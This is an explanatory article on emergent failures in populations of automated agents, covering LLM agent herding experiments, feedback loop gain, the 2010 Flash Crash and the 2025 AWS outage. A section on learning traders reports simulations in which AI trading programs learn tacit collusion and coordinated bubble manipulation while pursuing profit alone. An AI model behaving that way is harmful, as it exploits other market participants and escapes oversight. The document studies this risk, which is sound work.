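# Emergent dynamics and cascading failures in large populations of interacting agents

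## How reasonable decisions add up to harm

Emergent dynamics are patterns of behaviour that arise when many decision-makers respond to one another, and that none of them chose. Some are useful, such as when prices in a street market settle without anyone setting them. Others do damage. A depositor who hears that a bank is in trouble is sensible to withdraw her savings, but if all depositors do so, they can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Economists, ecologists and engineers have long studied such failures in markets, fisheries and power grids. AI researchers now study them too, because large numbers of programs that run on AI models now act for people and firms, and increasingly encounter one another.

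### Terms

An agent is a person, firm or program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driver choosing a route to work. An AI agent is a program that does this using an AI model. A language model agent is an AI agent whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government.

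A population is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, such as the drivers on a city's roads one morning. Emergence occurs when a population behaves in a way that none of its members does. For example, a traffic jam can form on a busy motorway without an accident, and the jam moves backwards while every car in it moves forwards.

A feedback loop occurs when an action changes the conditions that prompt the next action. In a crowded restaurant, diners talk louder to be heard over other tables, which makes the room noisier, so everyone talks louder still. A cascade is a sequence in which one agent's failure or choice triggers the same in others, which trigger more, as in a motorway pile-up. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one member of it. For example, a card network failure stops card payments in every shop at once, while a broken card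 reader affects only one shop.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

A safety test usually puts one agent in a fixed set of situations. In a population, much of what each agent observes results from what the others have just done, so a tester would have to know how the population behaves before choosing realistic test cases. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers nonetheless build and test AI systems in isolation.

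In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language model agents one computing job each and a choice between two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. Every agent saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all twelve groups, all 16 agents began by choosing A. The ten that A rejected then saw a crowded A and an idle B, and all ten switched to B, where two succeeded. The remaining eight all went back to A, and the work took four rounds. Leaving a crowded server for an empty one is a defensible choice, and an agent tested alone would have passed for making it. It caused delay here because ten agents made it at the same time. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents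 mostly retried A, and the jobs finished sooner.

Interaction can also produce preferences that single agents lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), populations of 24 agents played a game in which two agents at a time each picked a name, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. With two names on offer, the agents showed no preference on their first move. By the third interaction, their memories of earlier successes and failures had biased their choices, and the populations went on to favour one name as their shared convention. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), simulated populations of many sizes. In one case, a single agent preferred one word of a pair, but groups favoured the other word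 only once they had six or more members, so a test with four agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups.

Critics suggested that the models were only reproducing material about such games from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answered that sticking with a name that has just worked is a natural inference from the prompt, and that the critics had not fully addressed the collective bias, whose strength and direction differ from model to model. For testing, the origin of the habit matters less than the fact that single agents' first moves did not reveal where it would lead.

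*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the general point that a system can be unsafe even when each of its agents is safe. The paper calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. It shows that safety is not compositional by giving pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. The proof needs only one counterexample, so it doesn't show how often real agents combine badly. It also doesn't rule out testing the whole system, which the paper treats as a bigger agent.

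### Five routes to collective harm

Agents create feedback when they respond to something that their own responses change. For example, investors sell because a price is falling, and their sales make it fall further. Feedback does harm only if the responses reinforce the original disturbance, as these sales do, or oppose it too strongly or too late.

Imitation leads to herding, in which agents follow the choices of others instead of their own information. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks the fuller of two restaurants, which makes it fuller still when the next visitor arrives. Herding requires that agents see others' choices and trust them more than what they know themselves. Agents can differ in how many others must move before they follow. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that AI agents can fall into the same harmful pattern without communicating directly.

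When many agents depend on the same model, supplier or data source, a fault in it can make them all fail together, even if they never interact. This is called common-mode failure. For example, when the only boiler in a block of flats breaks down, every flat goes cold. Reid and colleagues note that operators can run many copies of one AI agent, each with the same flaw, which has no parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently. Even correct information can cause trouble if everyone uses it in the same way. In another part of the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues showed nine waiting agents accurate evidence that server A had recovered from a breakdown. With one model, all nine chose A in every one of 24 trials. A served six of them and B's two places went unused, although an agent that had chosen B alone would have been certain of a place.

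Contagion is the spread of a state, such as a flu infection, a default or an instruction, through contact between agents. Unlike imitation, it does not require the recipient to choose anything. A supplier whose customer defaults may be unable to pay its own bills, even if its decisions were sound. Contagion requires contact, susceptible agents, and enough transmission that each case causes at least one more on average.

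Agents tend to overuse a limited resource when many can draw on it and each gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the resulting loss. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with a catch, and fewer crews will turn back next time. Restraint tends not to last when those who hold back lose out and everyone else benefits. *Worse Together* (2026) gives another example of a shared resource, a single computing budget used by different researchers' AI agents.

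The routes to harm often combine. For example, agents that run on the same model tend to react the same way to the same signal, which strengthens any feedback loop between them.

### Loop gain

How strong is too strong? The answer depends on loop gain, written g: the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, relative to its size before. Suppose a sale pushes a price down by one penny, and the reaction to any fall is a further fall half as large. Then g is 0.5. The first penny leads to another half-penny, that to a quarter, and so on. For a shock of size s and a gain between 0 and 1, the total is

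s + sg + sg² + sg³ + … = s/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original shock, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, every round is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. A gain of 1 is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small further change moves the whole system to a different state.

The multiplier rises faster as the gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the multiplier from 5 to 10. A population can therefore absorb shocks for years and then stop absorbing them after a modest increase in how strongly its members react to one another. The formula assumes that the gain stays constant, but in reality it falls as sellers run out of things to sell and buyers step in. We can therefore use the formula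 to predict when a disturbance will start to grow out of control, but not where it will stop.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated this quantity from some 24 million price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1998 and 2010. In their model, each price change triggers n others on average, so n plays the part of g. One outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) price changes in all, of which n/(1 − n) are reactions to earlier changes, so n is also the share of price changes that come from the market reacting to itself. They put that share at about 30% in 1998 and over 70% from 2007, which means that one piece of outside news led to about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and more than 3.3 from 2007. The estimate assumes that news arrives at a steady average rate within windows of ten to thirty minutes. A burst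 of real news inside a window could look like self-generated trading, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general idea that price changes trigger further price changes.

The same threshold applies to contagion. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models people who pass on errors from an AI system that in turn learns from what they write. The model combines the strengths of these influences into one number, the factor by which an error is multiplied each round in the long run, so an error eventually grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The paper compares this factor to the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

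### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Many loops are stabilising: the response pushes against the disturbance, as a thermostat does. Delay can make such a loop swing. Let x be the distance from the desired state, and let agents remove a fraction k of the error they observe. If they see the current error, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

and with k = 1 an error of 10 disappears in one round. Now let their information be one round old:

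x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

With k = 1, the same error gives 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating, because the agents keep correcting an error that has already gone. With k = 0.5, the sequence runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and settles toward zero. With k = 1.2, the swings grow. The agents that rushed from server A to server B and back behaved in much the same way, reacting at full strength to the previous round's crowd.

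In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) analysed a version of this model in which a checker corrects the agents' false beliefs after a delay. With a delay of one round, the correction strength must stay below 1. With two rounds, the limit can fall to about 0.62, and longer delays lower it further. His experiments with language models give only partial support. Numerical estimates fluctuated more at the longer delay in five of six models, but a larger study on factual questions could not establish even the direction of the effect.

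A bather who continuously adjusts an unfamiliar shower can overcorrect because the water takes time to arrive. In *The shower equation*, Budd (2021) multiplies the fraction of the temperature error that the bather corrects each second by the delay in seconds. If the product is below about 0.37, the temperature settles smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it swings before settling, and above that it keeps swinging. If the water takes ten seconds to arrive, the bather must correct less than about 16% of the error each second for the temperature to settle.

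Reacting faster, the obvious remedy, can therefore make the problem worse. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2008) describes a car dealer whose sales rise permanently by 10%. The factory takes five days to deliver, and the dealer orders a third of any shortfall at a time. Her stock falls, then overshoots, then falls again. The swings become much worse when she tries to make up shortfalls in two days instead of three, and largely die away when she takes six. Her slower ordering is an example of damping, which is any rule or design that lowers loop gain, breaks a loop or slows it down.

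### Unintended harm, collusion and attack

Nobody in these examples wants the result. Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and overuse of a common resource is a standard case. In collusion, agents cooperate where others need them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high. In an attack, someone deliberately uses the agents to cause damage.

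The differences affect which remedies work. Letting agents communicate may fix miscoordination but make collusion easier, and searching for a culprit is useful after an attack but may find nobody after a stampede. The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker can exploit dynamics that would otherwise be harmless. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name, and once that minority was large enough, the entire population switched to that name.

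These questions have only recently become practical for AI agents. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for their August 2026 study were deliberately linking agents across business functions, but agents working for different people could already encounter one another in shared documents, calendars and code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the stability of multi-agent systems as a separate principle because safeguards for single agents cannot fully capture failures of interaction. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It added that advances in AI were tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

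## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and trading faster than people can react

Exchanges log the time and price of every trade, so financial markets provide some of the best evidence of how programs react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already more than 4% below the previous day's close, fell a further 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Traders call this the Flash Crash. Two federal regulators investigated it: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report that September. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary.

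### How a large sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 100 contracts at 1,100.00, another 100 at 1,099.75 and another 100 at 1,099.50. Someone who must sell 250 at once uses up the first two offers and half of the third. The best price available to the next seller is now half a point lower.

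Liquidity is the amount that people can trade without moving the price much. Market makers supply much of it by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they profit from the difference. They avoid holding what they buy for long because its price may drop before they can resell it. By 2010, high-frequency traders were doing much of this business, using programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second.

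The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure themselves against a fall. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 pm New York time, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

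### From the first sale to the pause

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. Officials identified the company to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed. The program's target selling rate was 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

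High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. Together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally kept. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund's program for the same buyers. Their trading also raised the total volume, and the program sold faster in response. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

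Arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match differ, spread the fall to the share market. They bought E-mini contracts, which had become cheap, and sold the shares in the index or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the index. SPY also fell by about 3%.

Too few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began to sell contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading in the E-mini, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. In their report, the regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The buy orders waiting in the book had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

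At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The halt was a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange paused trading if such a chain was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly 0.6%. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held an auction to find a single opening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

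### The second collapse, in individual shares

While the futures recovered, many shares went on falling. Market makers in shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and the first collapse triggered those pauses at many firms at once. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether their systems could cope with the volume, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades and leave them with positions they had not intended to hold. Some firms came back with less generous prices, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, since volume had risen almost tenfold.

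Brokers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead, so more sell orders arrived as buyers disappeared. In some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, which are prices so bad that nobody should accept them. Market makers can post them to meet a duty to quote a price at all times. Orders to sell at whatever price was available were filled at prices as low as one cent, and orders to buy were filled at up to $100,000.

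The exchange's five-second pause had stopped all trading in the E-mini, because the contract trades on only one platform. Shares trade on many venues, so when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in particular shares, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, recorded that Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 and that the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The Accenture trade came more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed.

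Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00 pm. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, but the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Why each rule made sense alone

Each rule in this sequence seems reasonable on its own. Large sellers often pace their orders by volume because a busy market can usually absorb more, and a seller who accounts for 9 of every 100 contracts traded is hard to notice. A high-frequency trader limits its losses from price jumps by keeping its holdings small. Arbitrage is normally useful because it keeps the prices of futures and shares in line. A market maker whose program keeps buying while hundreds of prices collapse may be trading on faulty data, so it is prudent to stop and check. Stop orders are a sensible precaution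 for investors who cannot watch the market all day.

The rules failed because each relied on how other traders usually behave. Volume is a good guide to liquidity when it comes from people who want to keep what they buy. On 6 May much of it came from firms trying to resell what they had just bought, but the fund's program treated all volume the same. Similarly, a market maker can leave the market safely if others stay, but the crash gave them all the same reason to leave at once.

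### Selling into volume that the sale helped to create

A small model shows how the fund's pacing rule could feed on itself. Suppose other traders would exchange 10,000 contracts a minute anyway, and that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract that it sells counts as one trade. If intermediaries then pass that contract on h times within the minute, it adds h further trades. With V for volume and S for the program's sales,

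S(t) = 0.09 × V(t−1)

V(t) = 10,000 + (1 + h) × S(t)

Each trip round the loop multiplies a change in volume by the loop gain, 0.09 × (1 + h). The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute, starting from a normal minute of 10,000 trades.

| Times each contract is passed on | Loop gain | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
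| 4 | 0.45 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,636 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 4,626 | grows without limit |

If the first buyers keep their contracts, the program raises volume slightly and its own sales soon level off. If each contract changes hands another four times, the program ends up selling about 80% faster than it began. The tipping point comes when intermediaries pass each contract on about ten times. The program can pass that point without being changed, because h depends entirely on what other traders do. Testing the program against a quiet day's trading records would therefore not have revealed the danger, because recorded volume does not respond to new sales.

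*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary written the day after the regulators' report came out, attributes the whole crash to this loop. The report's own figures suggest that the loop was only part of the cause. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or nearly 6,700 a minute, while prices were recovering quickly. Its selling speed therefore cannot explain the price unless we also consider how many buyers were present.

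These figures also help to explain the effect of the pause, which seems to have given slower buyers time to place orders before the next sale could go through. It did not stop the seller. We cannot be certain that the pause made the difference, because we cannot observe the same day without it, and a price that had dropped by 5% in under five minutes would have attracted bargain hunters eventually even without the pause.

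### The dispute over causes

The fund accounted for less than half of the selling. Up to 2:45, some longer-term investors sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance, while others bought only about 50,000. Intermediaries had to absorb the gap of 30,000 or pass it to the share market. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it, found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, about a fifth of that gap, on that day or the three days before it.

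In an early version of the same study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The later version compares how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second. The slower market makers normally bought as prices fell, but this relationship changed during the crash. High-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, and they did so in much the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. Watching their programs for unusual behaviour would therefore have given no warning, even though the programs contributed to the crash. The finding is also sometimes read as a defence of high-frequency traders.

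The agreement between this study and the regulators' report is weaker evidence than it looks. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report drew on a preliminary version of their analysis.

Other researchers doubted that the fund's program pushed prices down in the way the report describes. A seller can accept buyers' waiting offers, which uses them up, or post its own offer and wait for a buyer. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund only posted offers and waited, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that it used each method for about half of its orders. They also argued that the arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If so, futures fell further than they otherwise would have, because buyers in the share market were cut off from sellers in the futures market.

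Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for the cause earlier in the day. They call order flow toxic when too much of it comes from customers who are better informed than the market makers, who lose money by trading with them. To measure toxicity, they divide trading into blocks of equal volume and calculate the imbalance between buying and selling in each. A block of 1,000 contracts in which sellers started 700 trades and buyers started 300 scores (700 − 300)/1,000, or 0.4. The average score over recent blocks was abnormally high for hours before the crash, which would have given market makers a reason to withdraw before the fund began to sell. Andersen and Bondarenko later disputed the measure's value as a warning. They found that it peaked after the crash, not before, and that much of its apparent predictive power came from its mechanical link with trading volume.

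American authorities gave a different explanation in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. When other traders see many sell orders in the book, they expect the price to fall, so they sell or withdraw their offers to buy. According to the authorities, Sarao's program kept up to $200 million of such orders in the E-mini's book on 6 May, at times more than a fifth of all the visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

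Navinder Sarao's guilt doesn't show how much he contributed to the crash. His program was off by about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. He may well have helped reduce the number of buyers beforehand, which would make him one of several causes of the market's fragility, along with the news from Greece.

The best-supported explanation is a shortage of buyers willing to hold what they bought. It accounts for the program's fast selling during the recovery, and it fits a theoretical model by Huang and Wang (2008). In their model, staying in the market all day is costly, so market makers commit too little capacity to absorb a rare surge of selling. The price must then fall far enough before they will buy more, which can cause a crash even without bad news, fraud or a faulty program.

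### Price spikes that last less than a second

The Flash Crash unfolded over minutes, which was slow enough for staff at some firms to intervene. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched price records for many American shares on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011, looking for events too fast for people to intervene in. They reported the results in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) and *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They counted an event if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

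Among the longer events, larger price moves were rarer, following a regular pattern that researchers had long observed in markets. The pattern broke down once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs around 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in danger. Below these durations, they argued, people are too slow to take part and programs trade only with each other.

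They offered a model of crowding to explain the change. In the model, each program buys or sells according to whether each of the last m price changes was up or down. There are 2^m possible histories, and therefore 2^(2^m) possible rules. If m is 4, there are 65,536 rules. If m is 2, there are only 16, so 1,000 programs would average about 60 per rule. A program that must act within milliseconds has little time to process information, so it has to be simple, and many programs follow the same few rules. They then buy or sell together, and the price jumps. With more time, programs and people can use more varied strategies, and their trades are more likely to offset one another.

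The model is plausible, but price records cannot confirm it directly because they do not show who traded or what rule each trader followed. The crowds are inferred from the shape of the price moves.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, proposed a simpler explanation that does not require many interacting traders. American rules generally forbid an exchange to fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid this check by using an intermarket sweep order and promising to deal separately with the better prices on other exchanges. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

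Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at every cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and for 5,000 more at $9.99. A trader in a hurry to sell sends an order for 100 shares to B, as the rules require, and one for 1,100 to A. The price on A drops ten steps to $9.90, a fall of 1%, although B still has buyers for 5,000 shares at $9.99. The order sent to A would by itself meet all of Johnson and colleagues' criteria for a crash. Golub and colleagues examined the four most volatile months of 2006–2011 and attributed most of the small crashes they found to sweep orders of this kind.

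Trade records mark sweep orders, so this explanation is easier to check than the crowding model. It undermines the use of the 18,520 events as a count of programs rushing to trade in the same direction. It might also account for the change of pattern at short durations, because a single order finishes within milliseconds while a chain of reactions takes longer. Each explanation can hold for different events, and a sweep order can also set off reactions by other programs.

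Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events across several years of American share trading. They found that liquidity plays the dominant role in causing them and that the events follow a similar course from year to year. When there are few orders in the book, a price is easier to move, whether the selling comes from one order or many. Nobody can step in while the event is under way, so any protection has to be automatic, like the circuit breakers that the SEC introduced for individual shares after the Flash Crash.

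### Traders that learn

People wrote the rules that the programs of 2010 followed. A program can now find its own rules through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and repeats those that pay. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes experiments that he, Winston Dou and Yan Ji ran with a simple form of this called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. After every trade it updates the relevant entry:

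new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

The latest result includes the profit just made and the value of the resulting position. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 10 followed by a result of 20 becomes 11. The program mostly picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, which it does less often over time.

In the first set of experiments, several of these programs traded on private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively, they move the price against one another and reduce everyone's profit, whereas a cartel would trade less and earn more. The programs often came close to the cartel's result without exchanging any messages. When there was little random trading in the market, they learned to hold back because aggressive trading pushed the price past a threshold, after which the others became aggressive too. When there was a lot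 of random trading, they held back because a few unlucky losses had led them to abandon aggressive strategies permanently. At intermediate levels of random trading, they did not collude. When they did collude, the market became less liquid and its prices carried less information.

The second set is more directly about crashes. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) simulates a market with three main groups: a few well-informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited funds, and positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The speculators are learning programs that can also plan, which means they estimate how a trade today will change later opportunities. When good news arrives, they buy together and push the price above the asset's real value. The feedback investors follow and push it higher. The speculators then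 sell together at a profit, and the price falls back. They can also do the reverse, starting with a fall in the price.

Such a scheme ought to be hard to sustain. Once a bubble is large, each speculator would do better by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the group has little means of punishing a member that doesn't join in. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that when feedback trading was strong, the programs overcame both problems by learning a series of price thresholds that determined when to cooperate and when to retaliate.

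That condition links the result to loop gain. At a gain of 0.5, speculators who push the price up by $1 get a total rise of $2. The stronger the response, the less the speculators have to spend to create a bubble. The amplification in 2010 was an accident that cost most participants money, but in these simulations it is a source of profit, so programs that learn from profit are rewarded for finding and increasing it.

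De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had already shown that rational speculators may amplify the trades of feedback investors. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning programs in markets where a formula sets the price. It also derives a threshold at which market makers withdraw, and shows that conditions good enough to keep them in a calm market are not good enough to bring them back once they have left. If real markets share this property, they may not recover from another crash as quickly as they did on 6 May.

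Goldstein considers the simulations quite credible as a guide to real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of being in an experiment. But the results may also depend on the simulated market, which has feedback investors of a chosen strength, only a few speculators, and enough repetition for a strategy to settle. The experiments show that learning programs can discover the scheme without help. Goldstein notes, however, that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether real traders have learned it too.

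Trading programs that learn also expose a gap in the law. Regulators look for communication or intent when they investigate collusion, and the offence of spoofing depends on the trader's intention to cancel an order. A firm could deploy a learning program with no instruction except to make money, and the program could learn manipulation by trial and error. Goldstein suggests that regulators' reliance on evidence of communication or intent may need to change for algorithmic traders.

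## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and other runaway loops between automated systems

A market is not needed for prices to run away. Two programs are enough, as the price of a biology book showed in April 2011. *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992, was out of print, and two Amazon sellers each offered a new copy. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recorded how their prices moved. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

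0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27% and a loop gain well above 1. When Eisen worked out the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate give about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Nobody recorded the start of the spiral, but we can estimate its length. When somebody finally noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97. If bordeebook had also begun at $134.97, the number of rounds to the peak would be

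n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51

or about seven weeks at one round a day. The book would have cost around $1,455 after ten rounds and $169,000 after thirty.

Both rules had a sensible purpose. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. Neither program had an upper limit on price.

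Prices in this loop would have risen from any starting point, so anyone who multiplied the two factors could have predicted the rise. Loops in large computer systems are harder to find because many stay inactive until something else breaks.

### How two programs erased an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and databases. From 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time, many of its services in Northern Virginia failed or slowed down. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own Prime and Music streaming were down for hours. AWS published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

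DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. AWS uses automated programs to keep DynamoDB's DNS records current. One, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, applies the newest plan. Three copies of the Enactor work independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one fails.

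An Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. While it retried, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting old plans. Just then the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan even though it was now in use, which left the address record empty. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

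Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which program acts first. The collision involved no feedback loop. The Enactors took only the steps they were designed to take, and a test with a single Enactor could not have produced the collision.

### How the recovery overloaded itself

Engineers had restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40, less than three hours after the failure. The whole disruption lasted more than fourteen hours because the first fault had set off others.

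| Pacific time | What failed | What kept it going | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm – 2:40 am | Connections to DynamoDB | An empty record that the programs could not repair | Engineers restored the record |
| 2:25 – 5:28 am | Launches of new virtual machines | Attempts that timed out and rejoined the queue | Engineers limited new work and restarted managers |
| 6:21 – 10:36 am | Network connections for new machines | A backlog of delayed updates | Engineers reduced the load |
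| 5:30 am – 2:09 pm | Some load balancers | Health checks that switched between pass and fail | Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 am |

The launch failures are the clearest case of a loop. AWS rents out virtual machines, which run on its physical servers. Manager programs hold a lease on each server and confirm it every few minutes. Without a lease, AWS can't start a new virtual machine on that server. Confirming a lease required DynamoDB, which was down, so leases gradually expired during the night. Virtual machines that were already running kept working normally.

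When DynamoDB recovered, the managers tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The managers were making no progress even though the original fault was gone, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure and tried several measures. At 4:14 am they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected managers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am the managers held leases on every server.

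The network backlog that followed was a simpler problem, since it shrank once AWS processed updates faster than they arrived. But it set off another loop in the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across several machines. A checking system tests those machines and removes unhealthy ones from service. It was now testing new machines before their network settings arrived, so healthy machines failed one check, passed the next, and went in and out of service. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic rule that moved traffic away from entire locations. In some cases the remaining machines could not carry the load. AWS brought the healthy machines back by turning off the rule. The rule was meant to protect against faulty parts, but like the market makers' automatic pauses in May 2010, it removed working capacity when capacity was scarce.

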